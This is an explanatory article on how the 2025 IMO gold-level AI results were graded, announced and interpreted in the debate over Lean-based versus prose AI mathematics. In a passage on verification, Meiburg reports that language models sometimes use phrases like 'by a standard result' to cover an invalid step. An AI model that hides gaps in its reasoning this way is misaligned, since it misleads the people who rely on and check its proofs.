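# How the 2025 IMO gold results were read in the debate over formal and informal AI mathematics

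## The 2025 olympiad and the four AI results

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students, up to six from each country, work on six hard problems. In the second half of July 2025, four companies announced that their AI systems had solved most of that year's problems. The systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Those from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Harmonic, a start-up, wrote proofs as computer code that a program could check step by step. Researchers had long disagreed about which approach would take machines further in mathematics, and many of them took the July results as settling the question.

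Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems to solve in four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Contestants must prove their answers, so an answer alone earns little. Official markers called coordinators grade the proofs and give partial credit for incomplete ones. The 2025 papers took place on 15 and 16 July in Sunshine Coast, Australia. The medal cutoffs were 35 points for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* lists 72 golds among 630 contestants.

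A score of 35 equals five complete solutions, and it was an especially natural result in 2025 because Problem 6 was much harder than the other five. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives his ratings for the first five problems as 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15. He rated Problem 6 at 50, a level he has assigned to only two other IMO problems since 2000. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leaves exactly one square uncovered in every row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. The obvious guess, 4,048, is far too high, and someone who finds the true minimum is still far from proving it. All six members of the British team scored zero on Problem 6, but three of them won gold with full marks on the other five.

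None of the four AI systems solved Problem 6 either. A system that solved the other five problems therefore scored exactly the minimum for gold, and one point less would have meant silver.

### Formal and informal entries

In an informal entry, the system takes the problem in English and produces a solution in prose, as a student would. Someone who knows the mathematics then has to decide whether the argument is valid.

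A formal entry is code for a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof. The proof assistant used here is Lean, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Lean keeps a list of what is known and what still has to be shown. The user or an AI system applies "tactics", small programs that change this list, for instance by splitting one goal into two easier ones. Together, the tactics build an object that encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. Lean's core checker, the kernel, inspects that object and rejects any proof with a missing step.

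This guarantee covers only the proof of the Lean statement. Someone first has to translate the problem from English into Lean, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation is faithful.

Problems that begin "determine" add a further complication, because they ask for a value as well as a proof that the value is right. All five non-geometry problems in 2025 were of this sort, as Myers (2025) noted in *IMO 2025 problem statements* when he posted his own unofficial Lean versions. Problem 3, for example, concerns functions on the positive integers that satisfy a divisibility condition, and asks for the smallest constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) never exceeds *cn*. The answer is 4. Myers's Lean files leave two blanks for such problems, one for the answer and one for the proof. The usual benchmarks for Lean provers left a blank only for the proof, so a prover trained for them would need to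 get the answer from another source.

### The case for formal methods before 2025

For several years the best-known plan for an AI gold medal was the IMO Grand Challenge, which called for formal proofs. Daniel Selsam, then at Microsoft Research, was one of its founders, and Quanta Magazine covered it in 2020. Under the draft rules, the AI would receive each problem as a Lean statement and return a Lean proof. The stated reason was to remove ambiguity about scoring. The Lean kernel had to be able to check each proof within ten minutes, roughly the time a human judge spends on a solution, and there was no partial credit. The AI would have 4.5 hours per paper, the same as the students, with no limit on computing power. It also had to be open source and released publicly before the contest began.

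These rules reflected a preference about how mathematics should develop, as well as a wish for clean marking. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote in a reply to Thaman's (2025) forum thread, *gdm claims gold medal*, that the intent was "absolutely to demand the use of interactive theorem provers and open source methods".

There was also a technical argument for Lean, based on how models are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and its developers adjust it towards whatever earned a reward. With Lean, the reward takes almost no effort to determine, since it depends on whether the proof compiles. A prose proof needs a careful reader every time, because a model can produce pages of plausible argument with a false step in the middle. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) made this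 case for Lean, while acknowledging the drawback that people have written very little mathematics in it compared with prose.

Google DeepMind got around the shortage for AlphaProof, the Lean system it entered in 2024, by using a version of its Gemini language model to translate about one million prose problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were presumably inaccurate, but Hubert and colleagues point out that this did little harm in training, since an inaccurate translation is still a valid statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.

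The 2024 result seemed to support the argument. Experts translated the problems by hand. For the "determine" problems, another Gemini model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones before attempting full proofs of the rest. It proved three problems, taking two to three days on each, including the hardest on the paper, which only five students had solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, solved a fourth within 19 seconds of receiving its translation. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold cut-off.

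Google DeepMind mentioned in the same announcement that it had also tried a natural-language system, with promising results, but nobody had a comparable score from that approach. Jason Rute, who had set up the Lean community's machine learning forum, recalled in the discussion *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025) that Lean had been the only way to do well at the IMO in 2024. Even OpenAI had once worked on a formal prover for olympiad problems, which it presented as a step towards the Grand Challenge.

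The results of public chatbots in July 2025 also gave no sign that proofs written in prose were about to catch up. MathArena, a project that tests language models on fresh competition problems, ran the leading chatbots on the new IMO paper. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31 percent, as Gadgil (2025) reported in *AI for Mathematics*. That is about 13 points, well below bronze.

### The four systems of 2025

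| | OpenAI's experimental model | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | Aristotle (Harmonic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | Official problem text | Official problem text | Human-written formal statements, with answers from a separate model | Human-written formal statements, with answers from a language model |
| **Output** | Informal proofs | Informal proofs | Lean proofs; a geometry engine's proof for Problem 2 | Lean proofs; a separate solver for geometry |
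| **Time** | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit | 2 seconds to 3 days per problem; 4 more days for Problem 1 | Not given |
| **Human help** | None reported | Selected solutions and general hints | Translation of the problems | Translation of the problems |
| **Who checked** | Three former IMO medalists, for OpenAI | IMO coordinators | Software; the IMO certified the score | Software |
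| **Score** | 35 | 35 | 30 in the contest; five full proofs afterwards | Five full solutions, worth 35 at 7 points each |
| **Announced** | 19 July | 21 July | 23 July | 28 July |

OpenAI disclosed the least about its method. Its researcher Alexander Wei announced the result in a thread of posts, which Willison reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The system was an experimental language model that the company did not plan to release for several months. It worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without internet access or tools, and so without Lean. Three former IMO medalists graded each proof independently and had to agree unanimously on the final score. They gave the model full marks on five problems.

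Wei and his colleague Noam Brown emphasized generality. Brown wrote that the model was not built for the IMO and that the team had found new techniques for training on tasks whose results are hard to verify. That claim bears directly on the argument for Lean, which rested on the difficulty of rewarding prose proofs. But Brown's posts did not explain the techniques, and one participant in Asher's thread objected that a general method can still produce a specialized model. OpenAI did publish the proofs, which are written in a clipped style that Epoch AI compared to raw working notes, though it found their logic ordinary.

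Google DeepMind's entry was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model spends longer on hard questions. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) report that the system explored several possible solutions at once and could combine them before settling on an answer, a technique they call parallel thinking. The company had trained the model further by reinforcement learning on material that included theorem-proving data, given it access to a curated collection of good solutions to other problems, and added general hints on approaching IMO problems to its instructions. The model worked from the official problem texts and produced finished proofs within the students' time limit, whereas a year earlier the company had needed human translators and up to three days.

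The collection and the hints were a form of help. Students also study past solutions beforehand, but they can't consult them during the exam. Neither company disclosed how much computing it used in its 4.5 hours, so the matching time limits allow only a limited comparison.

*Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's language model of the same name, which writes Lean proofs organized around lemmas, smaller results that serve as steps towards the main one. Lean can check each lemma separately, so a failed attempt at the whole problem may still produce usable lemmas. At the simplest setting, the model writes a complete proof, receives Lean's error messages and tries again, up to 8 or 16 times per attempt. A middle setting adds an inner loop that applies the same process to each lemma the model could state but not prove.

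For the hardest problems, the system first generates around 5,000 conjectures without trying to solve the problem itself. If the problem concerns an unknown function, for instance, it might guess that the function is injective or periodic. It then tries to prove or disprove every conjecture. Whatever it proves goes into a pool of lemmas, which the system uses to propose more conjectures. After some days the pool holds several thousand facts. The system then ranks the lemmas, favoring those that are relevant and were difficult to prove, because the developers found that such lemmas were often crucial. A few hundred of the best go back to the model for another attempt at the main theorem.

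Human experts translated all the 2025 problems into formal language for Seed-Prover, after a separate ByteDance model had suggested answers to the "determine" problems. Problem 2, the geometry problem, went to an engine called Seed-Geometry because Lean's library had too little support for olympiad geometry. A language model suggests extra points and lines to add to the diagram, and the engine applies its rules until it derives the desired fact or can derive nothing new. Seed-Geometry solved Problem 2 in two seconds. ByteDance Seed (2025) reports that Problem 5 took a day and that Problems 3 and 4 took three days each, with proofs of about 2,000 and 4,000 lines of Lean, respectively.

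By 18 July, the organizers' deadline for AI submissions, Seed-Prover had found a correct construction for Problem 1 but no full proof, which earned it two points. Its contest score was therefore 30 (2, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 0), a silver. The proof of Problem 1 took four more days of searching and is another 4,000 lines long. Later accounts tend to obscure the silver score. Chen and colleagues credit the system with five of the six problems in their abstract, although a later table separates the four it proved in the contest from the fifth. Harmonic's paper lists Seed-Prover among the gold-level systems. Under the Grand Challenge rules, which give no partial credit, it would have had 28 points, the lowest silver score.

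The problem that held it up was the one Chen rates easiest for humans. The task is to find how many of *n* lines covering a triangular array of points can be "sunny", meaning parallel to none of the triangle's three sides. A person looking at the picture soon sees that for *n* of 4 or more, one line has to lie along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller copy of the same puzzle. According to Epoch AI, the two informal systems also struggled here, using paragraphs of algebra for a step that takes one sentence in a human solution.

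Harmonic's Aristotle did solve Problem 1, by an algebraic route through permutations that avoids the geometry. *Aristotle* (Achim, Best, Bietti and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's three parts. The first is a search through possible Lean proofs. Seed-Prover writes out a whole proof and then repairs it, whereas Aristotle builds one a few tactics at a time. A large language model with more than 200 billion parameters proposes the next step and estimates how promising each position is. One step may leave several goals that all need proofs, so the search picks the most promising step and then turns to the hardest goal it leaves, to find out early whether the approach will fail. The search can also try to prove a goal's negation, which keeps it from spending time on a false goal.

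In the second part, a model drafts an informal proof in prose, breaks it into short lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. The search then tries to prove them. If the main theorem remains unproved, the model receives the list of proved lemmas and revises its plan. In an informal draft for Problem 4, the model confused a sequence that decreases at some point with one that decreases at every step. The later translation into Lean corrected the mistake but kept the draft's underlying idea. Aristotle could also retrain its model on its own failed attempts while a problem was still unsolved.

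The third part is a fast geometry solver modeled on the original AlphaGeometry, and it works outside Lean. As with Seed-Prover, people translated the problem statements and a language model proposed candidate answers, in this case using some programming tools. Aristotle solved Problems 1 to 5. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* stressed that the proofs needed no human checking, and the company published them in full.

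Achim and colleagues give no running time for any of the five problems solved. The search may have taken up to twelve days, the time between the second exam paper and Harmonic's announcement of its result.

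## Grading, announcement dates and Tao's caution about comparisons

The four scores were not all awarded in the same way. The 2025 olympiad had no official AI contest, but the organizers invited several AI companies, for the first time, to present their work to students at a fringe event. The companies also tested closed-source models privately on the new problems. The closing-day statement of 19 July, which a participant copied into the Lean forum thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), described these arrangements. In it, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing a system had used, whether people had helped it and whether anyone could reproduce the result. The IMO could say, however, that a correct proof is valid, whether a student or an AI model wrote it.

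Two days later, Dolinar was more definite about Google DeepMind. In Luong and Lockhart's announcement, he confirmed that it had earned 35 points and said the graders had found its solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. The two statements are compatible because the coordinators marked only the answers. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge in a footnote that the IMO confirmed the answers were complete and correct but did not review the system, the processes or the underlying model. Dolinar therefore confirmed the score, but the company is the only source for the 4.5-hour limit and the description of the model's hints.

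ByteDance Seed also called its 30 points officially certified, thanked the IMO committee for help with the grading and said the committee had confirmed the score before publication. It quoted no IMO official, so this is the company's own account, but the two points for Problem 1 give it some support. Checking a proof in Lean gives no partial credit, so someone had to judge how much a correct construction without a full proof was worth, and the marking scheme for that was internal to the IMO.

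### What "officially graded" meant

Students' IMO scores are negotiated under set rules. Evan Chen (2025), a coordinator on Problem 3, describes the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. The coordinators first solve the problem themselves and write a marking scheme that gives points for particular steps. After the exam they read the scripts, then meet each team's leader, who makes the best honest case for the students, and the two sides agree on a score. The scheme for Problem 3 was so harsh that Chen several times had to call over the coordinator in charge of the problem to assure a leader that it really was that strict.

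In *IMO 2025*, Ragavan (2025), one of the volunteer graders, thought that no AI result had gone through anything like this. Ragavan called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", since consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from grading through channels that everyone in charge of the problems and the marking has endorsed. Ragavan also described a dinner just after the closing ceremony where employees of an AI company brought laptops over to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

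Ragavan did not name the company. The IMO president publicly backed Google DeepMind's score, which is stronger support than the word of a couple of coordinators, but neither the president nor the company described the grading procedure. That omission matters less for complete solutions, because a complete and correct proof earns seven points under any scheme, and anyone can read and check the DeepMind proofs. Strict and consistent grading matters more for incomplete solutions, and of the four AI scores, only ByteDance's includes points for one.

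OpenAI's score of 35 points did not come from official marking. Joseph Myers, a coordinator in 2025, wrote in Jiang's thread that he did not think any of the 91 coordinators on the Sunshine Coast had assessed the company's scripts. OpenAI relied on its three former medalists, who presumably did not have the IMO's marking schemes. One participant in the thread thought the proofs were so hard to read that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was.

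Members of the Lean forum had anticipated the problem three weeks earlier. On 28 June, Myers wrote that only coordinators who had just marked human scripts on the same problems could properly assess informal proofs, and that companies wanting such an assessment should have approached the organizers some time ago. Kevin Buzzard likewise wrote that a submission had to be marked "by coordinators rather than by the team itself". Both also objected to letting developers submit the best of a hundred AI attempts.

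Harmonic used Lean instead of graders to check its proofs, so *Aristotle* reports "gold-medal-equivalent performance" rather than a certified score. That is a fair inference from the proofs Lean accepted, as long as Harmonic's own translations into Lean were faithful.

### The missing common version in Lean

The IMO could have supplied Lean translations of the problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the IMO emailed the company about two months before the contest to ask about taking part in a formal version, in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and according to Brown, whose posts Willison reproduced, nobody approached it about a natural-language option. In another post, which a participant copied into Thaman's thread, Brown said the email offered to provide Lean versions immediately after the competition.

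Others knew little of the plan. Buzzard had suggested an official Lean translation to the organizers and received no reply, and at the end of June Myers had not heard that anyone intended to produce one. But at the start of the olympiad the chief coordinator asked Myers about providing Lean versions. Myers recalled in the forum thread *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025) that a few days later the conclusion was that all the AI participants wanted the problems only in English.

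This is odd, since ByteDance and Harmonic both needed Lean statements and prepared their own. Myers had published an unofficial set on 16 July, warning that companies reporting Lean results without a common version would have "earned criticism for evading comparability". When he asked Harmonic for its reasons, its chief executive, Tudor Achim, answered that there had been no official AI competition and so no official Lean statements, and suggested that the IMO organize them the following year.

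The choice of translation can affect the difficulty. Buzzard had pointed out in June that a team could privately try several versions of a statement until it found one that its system made progress on. There is no evidence that either company did so, but a common translation would have removed the doubt and let people compare the two Lean systems.

### Who announced when

The dispute over announcement dates began with a meeting that OpenAI did not attend. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, reported that the companies cooperating with the IMO met its representatives in person on 16 July, the day of the second exam paper, and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. Samin quoted an unnamed person involved, but a public statement by Harmonic supports the 28 July date. A week before its own announcement, Harmonic posted that the IMO Board had asked it and the other participating companies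 to hold their results until then.

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, at about 6 p.m. in eastern Australia. Ragavan wrote that an announcement came within an hour of the students receiving their medals, and the timing suggests that this was OpenAI's. Myers spoke that evening to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the closing party. With her agreement, he reported in Jiang's thread that the general sense of the jury and the coordinators was that it was "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results so close to the contest. The coordinators generally thought that companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Myers made clear that he could not speak for the IMO or its Board.

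He complained that OpenAI had made its announcement before the closing party. Some reports online put it before the closing ceremony, which would have been more discourteous, but according to both the time Brown gave and Ragavan's post, it came after the ceremony.

Brown replied that OpenAI had done what the IMO asked. He said the company had spoken to a board member, had waited until after the award ceremony as the member requested, and had never been asked to wait longer. His account is consistent with the reported meeting of 16 July, since a company outside the group might not have known what the others had agreed, and with Myers's understanding that OpenAI had not agreed to cooperate. So nothing on record shows that OpenAI broke a promise. A stronger criticism is that it could have asked the coordinators what they wanted, as other companies had done. Buzzard called the early announcement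 "quite distasteful" in Justin Asher's thread, and Asher and Jason Rute, who both wanted to discuss the result, proposed waiting until the other companies had reported.

Google DeepMind announced its result on Monday, 21 July. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote that the company had not announced it the previous Friday out of respect for the Board's original request. He said the Board had asked laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved, and that the company now had permission to announce. Willison had at first repeated a rumor that Google's public relations department had caused the delay, but corrected it after Hassabis's post.

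Hassabis's version gives conditions for publishing but no fixed date. If the Board did originally ask for 28 July, it must have relaxed the request for DeepMind after OpenAI's announcement, although no statement from the Board explains the change. ByteDance followed on 23 July, also before the reported date. It said that it had confirmed its score with the IMO committee, but did not mention permission to publish early. Harmonic waited until 28 July, and Myers thanked it for waiting. He noted in Meiburg's thread that many coordinators had been traveling home from Australia in the days after the contest and could not have answered journalists' questions about the AI results.

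According to the July 2025 minutes of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a committee member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning. The backlash came mainly from a lack of transparency and advance notice, and from a wish to keep attention on the children. Companies were also taking part in the IOI that summer, with protocols but no signed agreements.

### Tao's altered olympiads

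By 20 July, members of the Lean forum were also quoting a thread by Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won IMO gold as a student. Tao argued that AI capability can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and assistance a tool receives and on how people report its results. He observed that people tend instead to treat capability as a single quantity, so that a task is either within reach of current tools or not.

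Tao used the olympiad itself as his example. Contestants work alone with pen and paper, and their team leader has no part in the exam. Tao imagined the leader changing this format in seven ways. The students still wrote every solution, but a team that might not always reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold under some of the altered ones. The table applies his changes to the four AI systems, based on what the companies disclosed.

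| Change of format | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | ByteDance | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More time** | No extra hours; computing unknown | No extra hours; computing unknown | Yes, up to three days per problem in the contest | Unknown |
| **Rewritten questions** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Tools or reference works** | No | A collection of solutions | Lean and a geometry engine | Lean, a geometry solver and programming tools |
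| **Teamwork** | Unknown | Yes, in effect | Yes, in effect | Yes, in effect |
| **Hints or intervention** | None reported | General hints | None reported | None reported |
| **Picking the best script** | Unknown | Unknown whether staff chose | Lean rejected failed proofs | Lean rejected failed proofs |
| **Silent withdrawal** | No | No | No | No |

Tao gave two versions of the first change. In one, the students have several days for each question. In the other, they have the usual four and a half hours, but the leader puts them in an expensive time-acceleration machine in which months or years pass. ByteDance's running times match the first version. The second is the worry about OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose computing use is unknown. In Meiburg's thread, the mathematician Emily Riehl asked Achim how long Harmonic's whole process had taken, and there is no answer in the thread. In her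 later Scientific American article, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, she nevertheless wrote that both Lean systems had needed days.

The formal statements given to the Lean systems included the answers to the "determine" problems. Myers called this "easy mode". Achim replied that Harmonic's prover had received only the final value from the system that proposed it, without the reasoning behind it. If so, Harmonic's software did find the answers, and the objection applies only to the prover considered on its own.

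Teamwork is harder to compare with what software does. Gemini's parallel thinking is close to six students sharing their progress on one problem, and ByteDance's pool of lemmas and the exchange between Aristotle's components had a similar effect. OpenAI's researchers credited their result partly to using more computation while the model worked. One of them, Jerry Tworek, said that there had been no "evaluation harness", meaning no extra software built around the model for the test, but this doesn't establish whether many copies of the model ran side by side.

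Google DeepMind's general hints were weaker than the help Tao had in mind, in which a leader suggests promising approaches and steps in when a student spends too long on a bad one.

Riehl's main objection was about how solutions are selected. She wrote that AI models often write several solutions and grade them to find the strongest, which is like letting a group of students work separately and submit only their best attempt. Human scores would probably rise too under that rule. In Tao's version the team leader chooses, which is an important difference. Myers's proposed protocol had allowed several attempts if the AI itself decided which ones the coordinators should look at and kept to a human-like length. The Lean systems meet at least the first condition, because the checker rejects failed proofs without human judgment. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind disclosed how many full solutions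 its system had written or whether employees helped choose which ones went to the graders. Alexander Wei said that OpenAI's model had recognized that it lacked a correct solution to Problem 6, so it seems to have done some of the judging itself.

The last row is uniform because a company that withdraws without saying so never appears in such a table. All four reported failing Problem 6, and ByteDance published a silver. But the closing-day statement did not name the companies that had tested models, and Buzzard had worried in June that those with poor results would say nothing. Companies did have a reason to stay silent. Before the contest, the mathematician Patrick Massot wrote in Jiang's thread that the AlphaProof team had said it did not want to compete in 2025, because a gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. Massot added that this could be a bluff.

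Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons among AI models, or between models and contestants, without a controlled test whose rules the competing teams had not chosen. He would not comment on any self-reported result "for which the methodology was not disclosed in advance of the competition". Many readers took this as a rebuke to OpenAI, the only one of the four companies that had announced a result by then. He added a note that his remarks were not specific to any single result. They also apply to the other three results, since none of the companies appears to have published its test conditions beforehand, and even Google DeepMind, whose score was officially confirmed, self-reported its method.

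Coordinators who discussed the thread broadly agreed. Evan Chen found medal comparisons between humans and computers more distracting than helpful. He noted that the first five problems had been unusually accessible, with 45 contestants tied on 35 points. Ragavan added that the exam changes so much from year to year that a precise comparison with the 2024 AI results was nearly impossible.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Tao's objections were valid but made little difference to the main lesson. He saw no reason to discount running many copies at once, because AI systems can also do that outside an exam. He also argued that nearly any high-school student given all the advantages Tao listed, except proof assistants, internet searches and hints that gave away the first step, would still almost always score zero. He therefore thought that a system that scored 35 had shown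 considerable ability, whatever the exact conditions.

This is a strong reply to anyone who used Tao's thread to dismiss the results altogether, which Tao himself had not done. It helps much less in deciding between prose and Lean, because Mowshowitz granted that the undisclosed details mattered for comparisons between models, and judging the two approaches means making that kind of comparison.

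## Which approach had won: four readings of the results

Many people compared the approaches anyway, some within hours of OpenAI's announcement. By early August 2025 they had reached four conclusions: that reasoning in prose had overtaken Lean, that Lean kept the most important advantage, that the two were merging, and that this olympiad's results could not show which was better.

### Informal reasoning had overtaken formal methods

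OpenAI's researchers made the strongest case for proofs in prose, in posts reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025). Noam Brown compared the olympiad with the AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program can mark an AIME answer instantly, whereas an IMO proof runs to pages and takes experts hours to grade. Alexander Wei wrote that progress on such proofs required "going beyond the RL [reinforcement learning] paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards". If OpenAI could train a model to write sound proofs without such rewards, the main technical argument for Lean was much weaker. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the work also took only three people two months, and they used general-purpose techniques rather than formal verification tools.

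Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the system as "an LLM [large language model] doing math and not a specific formal math system". He called it part of the company's main push towards general intelligence. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, took the remark as a sign that OpenAI was well on its way to general intelligence, though five olympiad problems are weak evidence for that conclusion.

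Google DeepMind's announcement could be read the same way. Luong and Lockhart included a diagram with an arrow from a 2024 box labeled "Formal mathematics" to a 2025 box labeled "Informal mathematics". According to The Decoder's *AI math olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols*, Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at the company, called the results part of a "long-term shift" that moves AI closer to human intelligence.

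Some Lean users agreed, at least in part. Jason Rute wrote in Justin Asher's thread that Lean's position as the only route to a good IMO score was "starting to change". Asher thought the result shifted the emphasis from training models specifically for Lean to giving general models the tools to use it.

Epoch AI's forecasts before the contest help explain the excitement. It gave AlphaProof, or Google's best similar system, a 70 percent chance of gold. It gave a 60 percent chance that some general language model would solve three problems, and a 5 percent chance that one would solve Problem 3 or 6 or find a truly creative solution. Two language models then solved Problem 3. But Greg Burnham noted, in a post that Mowshowitz quoted, that more than 15 percent of the contestants also solved it, the highest share for a Problem 3 in ten years.

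ByteDance's own paper gives this reading some support. *Seed-Prover* opens with the familiar argument for training models in Lean, but its results table lists the five problems Gemini solved in natural language as the previous best for IMO 2025, beside Seed-Prover's four.

The main weakness of the case is that nobody outside the two companies could examine the general techniques. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus of New York University called the results "awfully impressive" but saw little reason to assume that unknown methods would work beyond olympiad problems. They also doubted that OpenAI's system was a standard language model, because its scratchy prose was so unlike the output of earlier models. That doubt made the claim of wide application harder to accept.

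Formal methods may have contributed to the prose results. The Decoder noted that the companies could have used symbolic verifiers in training, and Epoch AI had thought it plausible that AlphaProof generated some of Deep Think's training data. Google DeepMind disclosed only that the training material included theorem-proving data, so this remains a guess. The two approaches ended with equal results on the problems. The clearest advantages of the prose systems were that they did not need the problems translated into a formal language and took much less time than Seed-Prover.

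### Formal proof kept the advantage that matters

Harmonic answered that someone still has to check a proof after a model has found it. In its announcement, the company described a "verification problem", in which AI tools turn people from creators into checkers. Software engineers, for example, spend less time writing code and more time confirming that the AI's code is right. Lean would take over the checking. Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, said that in the quantitative fields Aristotle supports, "we actually do guarantee that there’s no hallucinations" (quoted in The Decoder, *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content*, 2025).

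Harmonic's paper *Aristotle* granted that the prose results were impressive but argued that checking a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard for a person as creating one. ByteDance's researchers called formal languages such as Lean "far more cost-effective than human experts and more reliable than LLM judges".

Checking proofs at an olympiad takes a manageable amount of work because the coordinators already know the solutions, but open problems have no marking scheme. On 19 July, in Jiang's thread, Rute asked whether people would read a claimed solution to an open conjecture if a model returned it in English instead of Lean. Martin Dvořák answered "No." Chris Birkbeck would spend about ten minutes at most on such a proof, having seen Gemini answer open questions by citing plausible-sounding theorems that turned out to be wrong. Others were more willing. Andy Jiang would read the first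 solution a system submitted, though perhaps not a second if the first was wrong. Junyan Xu generally trusted Gemini's proofs and thought any mistakes were probably honest ones that it could correct.

Alex Meiburg, who submitted several of Aristotle's proofs to Lean's mathematical library, explained in Asher's thread why a gap in a model's proof is worse than one in a textbook. A reader can trust that a human author who skips a step has the full argument in mind. Language models, Meiburg wrote, sometimes use phrases such as "by a standard result" to gloss over an invalid step.

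Some Lean users were surprised that Google DeepMind presented working without Lean as progress. Mario Carneiro, a Lean developer, wrote in Thaman's thread that it was "a bit funny that they sell not using formal methods as a positive". Eric Wieser replied that "this community is quite biased" and that the wider public had seen the Lean requirement as a weird restriction.

Wieser had a point, since mathematicians have long relied on prose proofs and human referees, and this exchange took place on a forum for people who use Lean. The prose systems had also been more reliable than their critics might have expected. Epoch AI stressed that each had a single submission per problem and still produced five proofs without a logical gap. Rute had said that an English proof would be worth reading if the system was right often enough, or if it filtered out its own wrong answers. According to Wei, OpenAI's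 model filtered out a wrong answer on Problem 6. Still, five olympiad proofs and one admitted failure are little evidence of how often a model's proofs of open problems would be correct.

### The two approaches were merging

In the announcement that contained Google DeepMind's diagram, Thang Luong, who led the technical work on the 2025 entry, and Edward Lockhart also wrote that the company was still making progress on AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry. They expected agents that combine fluency in natural language with rigorous reasoning, including "verified reasoning in formal languages", to become invaluable to mathematicians and scientists. The diagram's arrow from formal to informal therefore described the company's entries in two successive years, not a decision to give up on Lean.

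Both Lean systems of 2025 already reasoned in prose before they wrote code. Seed-Prover produces a long chain of thought in ordinary language and then writes its Lean proof. Its developers randomly added natural-language hints and whole prose proofs to its training prompts so that it would learn to use them.

Besides drafting whole proofs in prose, Aristotle works through a hidden chain of thought before each step of its search and writes prose comments among the lines of Lean. Early in training, Harmonic's developers had to force it to write these comments. Later, rewarding successful proofs was alone enough to make comments appear almost everywhere, which the developers took as confirmation that informal reasoning helps the formal search.

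Harmonic's system and ByteDance's both combined prose reasoning, lemmas and feedback from Lean, a similarity that Harmonic's researchers called "convergent evolution". The phrase describes two Lean teams arriving at similar designs, which is weaker evidence that the formal and informal approaches were merging. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on the informal side, had just done as well without using Lean in the contest.

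Developments outside the contest fit the idea of a merger better. Rute pointed to recent provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, whose developers had successfully applied general language-model methods almost directly to Lean. According to Asher, research groups used to generate large amounts of synthetic Lean data and train on it with a search method like that of AlphaZero, the Go program, but were now simply teaching language models to write Lean. Rute added that some of the work around Lean, such as translating a statement faithfully or breaking a proof into lemmas, is hard to check automatically. If OpenAI's techniques really did help with hard-to-verify tasks, they could improve formal provers too.

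Someone who believed that prose had won could accept all this and still argue that Lean is secondary if a general model does the reasoning and Lean only checks the result. Asher came close to this position in Jiang's thread, saying it would be surprising if a model could solve a hard conjecture but not formalize the proof. Jiang objected that plenty of people can solve such problems without being able to formalize their proofs. In Asher's thread, Jared Green asked how much of the improvement in prose would remain once Lean was brought back, and nobody there had an answer.

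### The contest could not decide

On 7 August, Epoch AI argued that the medals had revealed little about AI's progress. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. On Evan Chen's difficulty scale, the five solved problems of 2025 were rated from 5 to 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Because the 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, it could not show whether a system's limit was nearer to 30 or to 45.

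This gap affects the comparison between prose and Lean. The informal systems had no chance to match AlphaProof's solution to the 40-rated problem, because the 2025 exam had no problem of similar difficulty. For the same reason, Harmonic could not show that Aristotle had surpassed AlphaProof.

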